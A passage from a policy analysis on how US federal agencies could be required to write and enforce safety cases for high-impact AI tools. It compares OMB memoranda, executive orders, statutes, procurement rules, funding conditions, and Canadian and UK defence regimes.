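Fixed minimum practices are easier to enforce than safety cases. An inspector can establish in an afternoon whether an agency tested a tool, but might need months to judge whether a safety case's argument is convincing. Agencies have struggled even with simple duties, such as keeping records of their tests. Requiring safety cases before agencies meet these simpler duties could produce more documents that nobody reads.

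The US Navy's submarine programme is a good argument for fixed requirements. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the navy created SUBSAFE, which sets detailed requirements and demands evidence that each submarine meets them. According to the MIT Energy Initiative testimony, the navy had previously lost a submarine every two to three years on average. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. This is a before-and-after comparison, not a controlled study, but the safety case literature has no example as striking.

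Submarines also resemble one another much more than federal AI tools do. The navy can specify how to inspect a pipe joint because it knows what pressure the joint must withstand and how joints fail. OMB cannot write an equally specific test for every AI tool, and a tool that performs badly can still pass a general one. Minimum practices therefore work best as a foundation, with a safety case added where the remaining judgement is difficult and a mistake would be serious.

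British defence guidance has a rule of thumb, the McDermid Square, for deciding how much work a safety case needs. As Habli and colleagues describe it, the square plots the novelty of the problem against the novelty of the solution. The newer they are, the more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny the system needs. An agency would also have to consider how serious the possible harm is, since using a familiar statistical score can still lead to the wrong person going to jail.

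Under such a rule, a language model that recommends denying disability benefits would need a full safety case, while a tool that sorts scanned pages by date would need only ordinary testing. A well-understood tool that helps inspectors choose which bridges to visit first might need a few pages setting out the claim, the main doubts and the evidence that addresses them. If a tenth of the 445 high-impact uses needed full cases, and each review took four person-months, about 15 reviewers could finish the first round in a year.

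## How a requirement could be imposed and enforced

Agencies are already allowed to write safety cases, but few are likely to take on that much work unless they have to. The White House could require it by memorandum or executive order, and Congress could require it by statute or as a condition on funding. Officials who write government contracts could require vendors to provide the supporting evidence.

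### Five legal routes

The disability agency would write much the same safety case under any of these rules. The choice between them matters more if the agency refuses to write one, or if a new president dislikes the rule.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What undoes it | Can an affected person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies, with exceptions that OMB chooses | OMB | A new memorandum | Rarely |
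| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president, usually through OMB | A new order | Rarely, since most orders rule it out |
| Statute | Whomever Congress names | Congress, and sometimes the courts | Another statute | If Congress allows it, and sometimes under general administrative law |
| Procurement rule | Vendors, and the officials who buy from them | Contracting officers | A new policy or rulemaking | Rarely, since the person is not a party to the contract |
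| Funding condition | Whoever receives the money, including states | Congress, GAO and the agency that pays out grants | Often the end of the budget year | Rarely |

OMB could act fastest, because it could add a safety case to the minimum practices in M-25-21 without asking Congress. An executive order carries more weight inside the government but is just as easy to revoke. President Biden signed his main AI order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. An order can last if later presidents find it useful. Trump's 2020 order on agencies' use of AI stayed in effect through the Biden years, and OMB still cites it in M-25-21.

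GSA's AI contract clause shows that a procurement rule can take effect quickly. Will reported that GSA consulted twice on drafts and then adopted the clause as a deviation. Under a General Services Administration (2026) memo, such deviations may add wording that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. An OMB rule on safety cases could therefore reach new contracts fairly soon.

The clause gives the government some power over vendors. A vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But if the government ends the contract because of the vendor's failure, GSA capped the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

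A safety case requirement in the Federal Acquisition Regulation would cover purchases across most of the government. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no acquisition rule yet governs even how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. The council that writes the regulation could add the requirement while it rewrites 16 parts in its second round of proposals, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. A procurement rule would not cover tools that agencies build with their own staff.

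Congress could also forbid agencies to spend money on a high-impact tool without an accepted safety case. In GAO's view, an agency that breaks such a ban also violates the Antideficiency Act and must report the violation to Congress. Congress often puts these bans in annual spending laws, where they lapse unless it renews them. M-25-21 does not bind states, but Congress can attach conditions to the large federal grants they use to run Medicaid and food assistance.

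A claimant can usually challenge a denial of benefits in court, whichever route the government chooses. In a Social Security case, the judge decides whether the agency followed the law and had substantial evidence for the denial, not whether its software was safe. Claimants have also won on constitutional grounds, as in 2016, when a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated disabled adults' right to due process by using an unreliable formula to set their Medicaid budgets.

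A statute could go further and make a denial invalid if the agency used a tool without an accepted safety case. The claimant would then get a new decision from an officer working without the tool. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. A safety case would give a judge a written explanation, but an agency that expected lawsuits might let its lawyers remove candid doubts from it.

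### A memo that lasted 371 days

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) on 28 March 2024. The memo cited two statutes and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order and then told OMB to revise the memo within 60 days. M-25-21 replaced it on 3 April 2025.

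The deadline for M-24-10's minimum practices had passed only four months before M-25-21 replaced that memo and gave agencies another year. Any agency with a full year's extension under M-24-10 never had to comply with its minimum practices.

Policy changes between administrations would disrupt a safety case requirement more than a checklist, because officer trials, skilled reviewers and contract rights take a long time to arrange. Managers who expect the next administration to drop a rule have good reason to ask for an extension and wait.

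The two statutes did survive. One of them, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, whichever memo is in force. But the Act leaves most of the content to OMB, so it would not preserve a safety case requirement.

### The Senate bill of 2024

In June 2024 Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced S. 4495, the *PREPARED for AI Act*, to put many of these duties into law. Like M-25-21, it focused on AI whose output is a principal basis for important decisions. Its definition of an "adverse outcome" included wrongly denying someone a benefit.

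Before using such a tool, an agency would have had to get documentation from the supplier, test the tool in a real-world setting, and estimate how likely and serious any adverse outcomes would be. It would also have had to train staff not to rely on the tool too much. Finally, it would have had to determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks. OMB and two congressional committees could have demanded that determination and its supporting documents.

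This was closer to a safety case than M-25-21 is, because the agency would have had to draw a conclusion from its evidence. But the bill did not require a structured argument or approval from outside the agency. It also had a drafting problem, because it required the agency to determine whether the benefits outweighed the risks but did not clearly forbid the tool if they didn't. It said only that the agency "may decide to reevaluate the use case".

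The bill was stricter about waivers. Only the agency's head or a designated deputy could grant one, and the waiver had to include a plan for complying. The agency had to send it to Congress and OMB within 15 days, and OMB had to check whether the waiver was improper. If the agency still did not comply after a year, it had to stop using the tool. But the bill also added national security as a third ground for a waiver.

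Unlike M-25-21, the bill left out independent regulators such as the NRC but had no general exclusion for national security systems.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the bill by 8 votes to 3 on 31 July 2024, according to the committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024). No Republican on the committee voted for it, and four who were absent recorded their opposition. The committee did not file its report until 16 December. The Senate put the bill on its calendar that day, the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*. The bill died when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

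The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill's policy and reporting duties would cost $9 million over five years. That is about $20,000 for each of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, far too little to pay for the tests in the disability example.

### The frontier-AI bills of 2026

Congress has since considered many more AI bills. By September, members had introduced dozens to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In August, one congressman wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

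By early December 2026, the three main proposals on frontier AI were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As Transformer describes them, the bills regulate the companies that develop models, and none would require an agency to justify its own use of a model.

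The disability agency could therefore buy a model that had passed every federal test and still use it to deny thousands of valid claims. These laws could help indirectly if the regulator shared its test results with agencies to use as evidence about the model.

A few bills concern the government's own use of AI. The law firm Steptoe's list of federal AI bills includes the REAL Act, which covers the much narrower subject of officials' use of generative AI in publications.

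### Canada's four levels

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, has had a *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision | Who approves operation |
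|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | The system | No special approval |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | The system | No special approval |
| III | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Permanent | A person | The Treasury Board |

The directive also requires expert review at Level II and above. At every level, a senior official in charge of the programme approves the assessment, and the department must publish the results before using the system.

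None of this is a safety case, because nobody has to argue that the evidence shows the system is safe enough. But unlike M-25-21, the directive requires permission from outside the department for the riskiest systems.

The department itself answers the questions that determine a system's score. A score above 50% of the maximum puts the system at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the tool reduces the score by 15%. A system at 55% would then drop to Level II, where it needs no special approval and can make the final decision alone. A department that overrates its precautions could therefore avoid the duties meant to check those precautions.

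The evidence on compliance is only indirect. In 2024 a register led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 AI tools in the Canadian government, while departments had published only 18 impact assessments. Many of the 303 may not make or support decisions about individuals, so the gap does not show how many departments broke the rule.

### British defence

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It explains how staff should apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life. The ministry already requires safety cases for its equipment, so the safety case for a drone or a vehicle has to cover any AI that affects its safety. The directive does not require a separate safety case for every AI tool.

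Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for that part's compliance. The riskiest proposals go to more senior officials or ministers. The officials responsible for the equipment sign the safety case under the existing rules.

There appear to be no public figures on how many projects comply. The ministry also judges its own work, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft. It has since set up the Defence Safety Authority, which is independent of the commands that operate the equipment but still part of the ministry.

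### American defence and intelligence systems

M-25-21 excludes much of the work of defence and intelligence agencies, but the Defense Department still has to follow the memo for ordinary administration, such as hiring.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2023 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They consider whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

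The military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, which covers equipment in general, requires engineers to identify hazards and reduce the risks. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a service's acquisition chief can accept a high one. M-25-21 does not set out which officials can accept which levels of risk in this way.

These rules suit weapons better than a tool that helps an intelligence analyst decide whom to watch. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security systems that banned some uses and required testing and risk assessments for high-impact ones. The framework came from a presidential memorandum, so a later president could drop it as easily as they could drop an OMB memo.

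Department policy can be just as fragile. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a board that could waive non-statutory requirements to speed up AI adoption. The board could presumably waive a safety case requirement that was based only on department policy.

An agency can have a secret safety case reviewed without publishing it. The US Navy's reactors do not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the navy has had the NRC and its expert committee review classified reactor designs. An intelligence agency could likewise give its case to specialists with security clearances who work outside the agency. The reviewers would need to see the test results and be able to report to a congressional committee if the agency overruled them.

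S. 4495 would have let two committees request a classified list of secret AI uses and the agency's determination on any high-risk use. The public would have received an unclassified summary of each use. A safety case rule could add yearly totals of the safety cases reviewers accepted and refused, unless the totals would reveal something secret.

### Consequences for breaking the rule

Publication is the least expensive way to enforce the requirement. For most tools, an agency could publish the top claim and its limits, the main test results, any unresolved defeaters, the office that accepted the risk and the date when the safety case lapses. It would keep the test files private so that the vendor could not train the model on them. But publication works poorly when agencies face no consequences for leaving fields blank, as the gaps in the 2025 inventories show.

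Under M-25-21, agencies judge for themselves whether they must stop using a high-impact tool. A better method would be to link the safety case to the tool's security authorisation. If the two expired together, the agency would have to stop using the tool unless it renewed both. M-24-10 moved towards this by telling Chief AI Officers to help the officials who issue these authorisations assess the risks of AI. M-25-21 does not list this among the Chief AI Officers' duties.

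Withholding only the money for the AI tool makes more sense than cutting the agency's whole budget, which would hurt the people it serves. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 already lets OMB restrict an agency's technology funds to hold the agency's head accountable. OMB could release enough money for a trial and hold back the rest until someone outside the project accepts the safety case. The agency could similarly make part of a vendor's payment depend on the vendor providing the promised evidence.

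Audits can reveal whether a safety case matches what the agency actually does. If one case in ten had a serious fault, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At four person-months per case, auditing that sample would take about ten people one year. GAO and inspectors general cannot switch off a tool, so the rule would need to set a deadline for fixing serious faults and suspend the tool if the agency missed it.

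Auditors would also need to sample the tools that agencies had classified as not high-impact, because those tools would have no safety cases. S. 4495 would have required GAO to report every year for five years on whether agencies were classifying their AI uses correctly.
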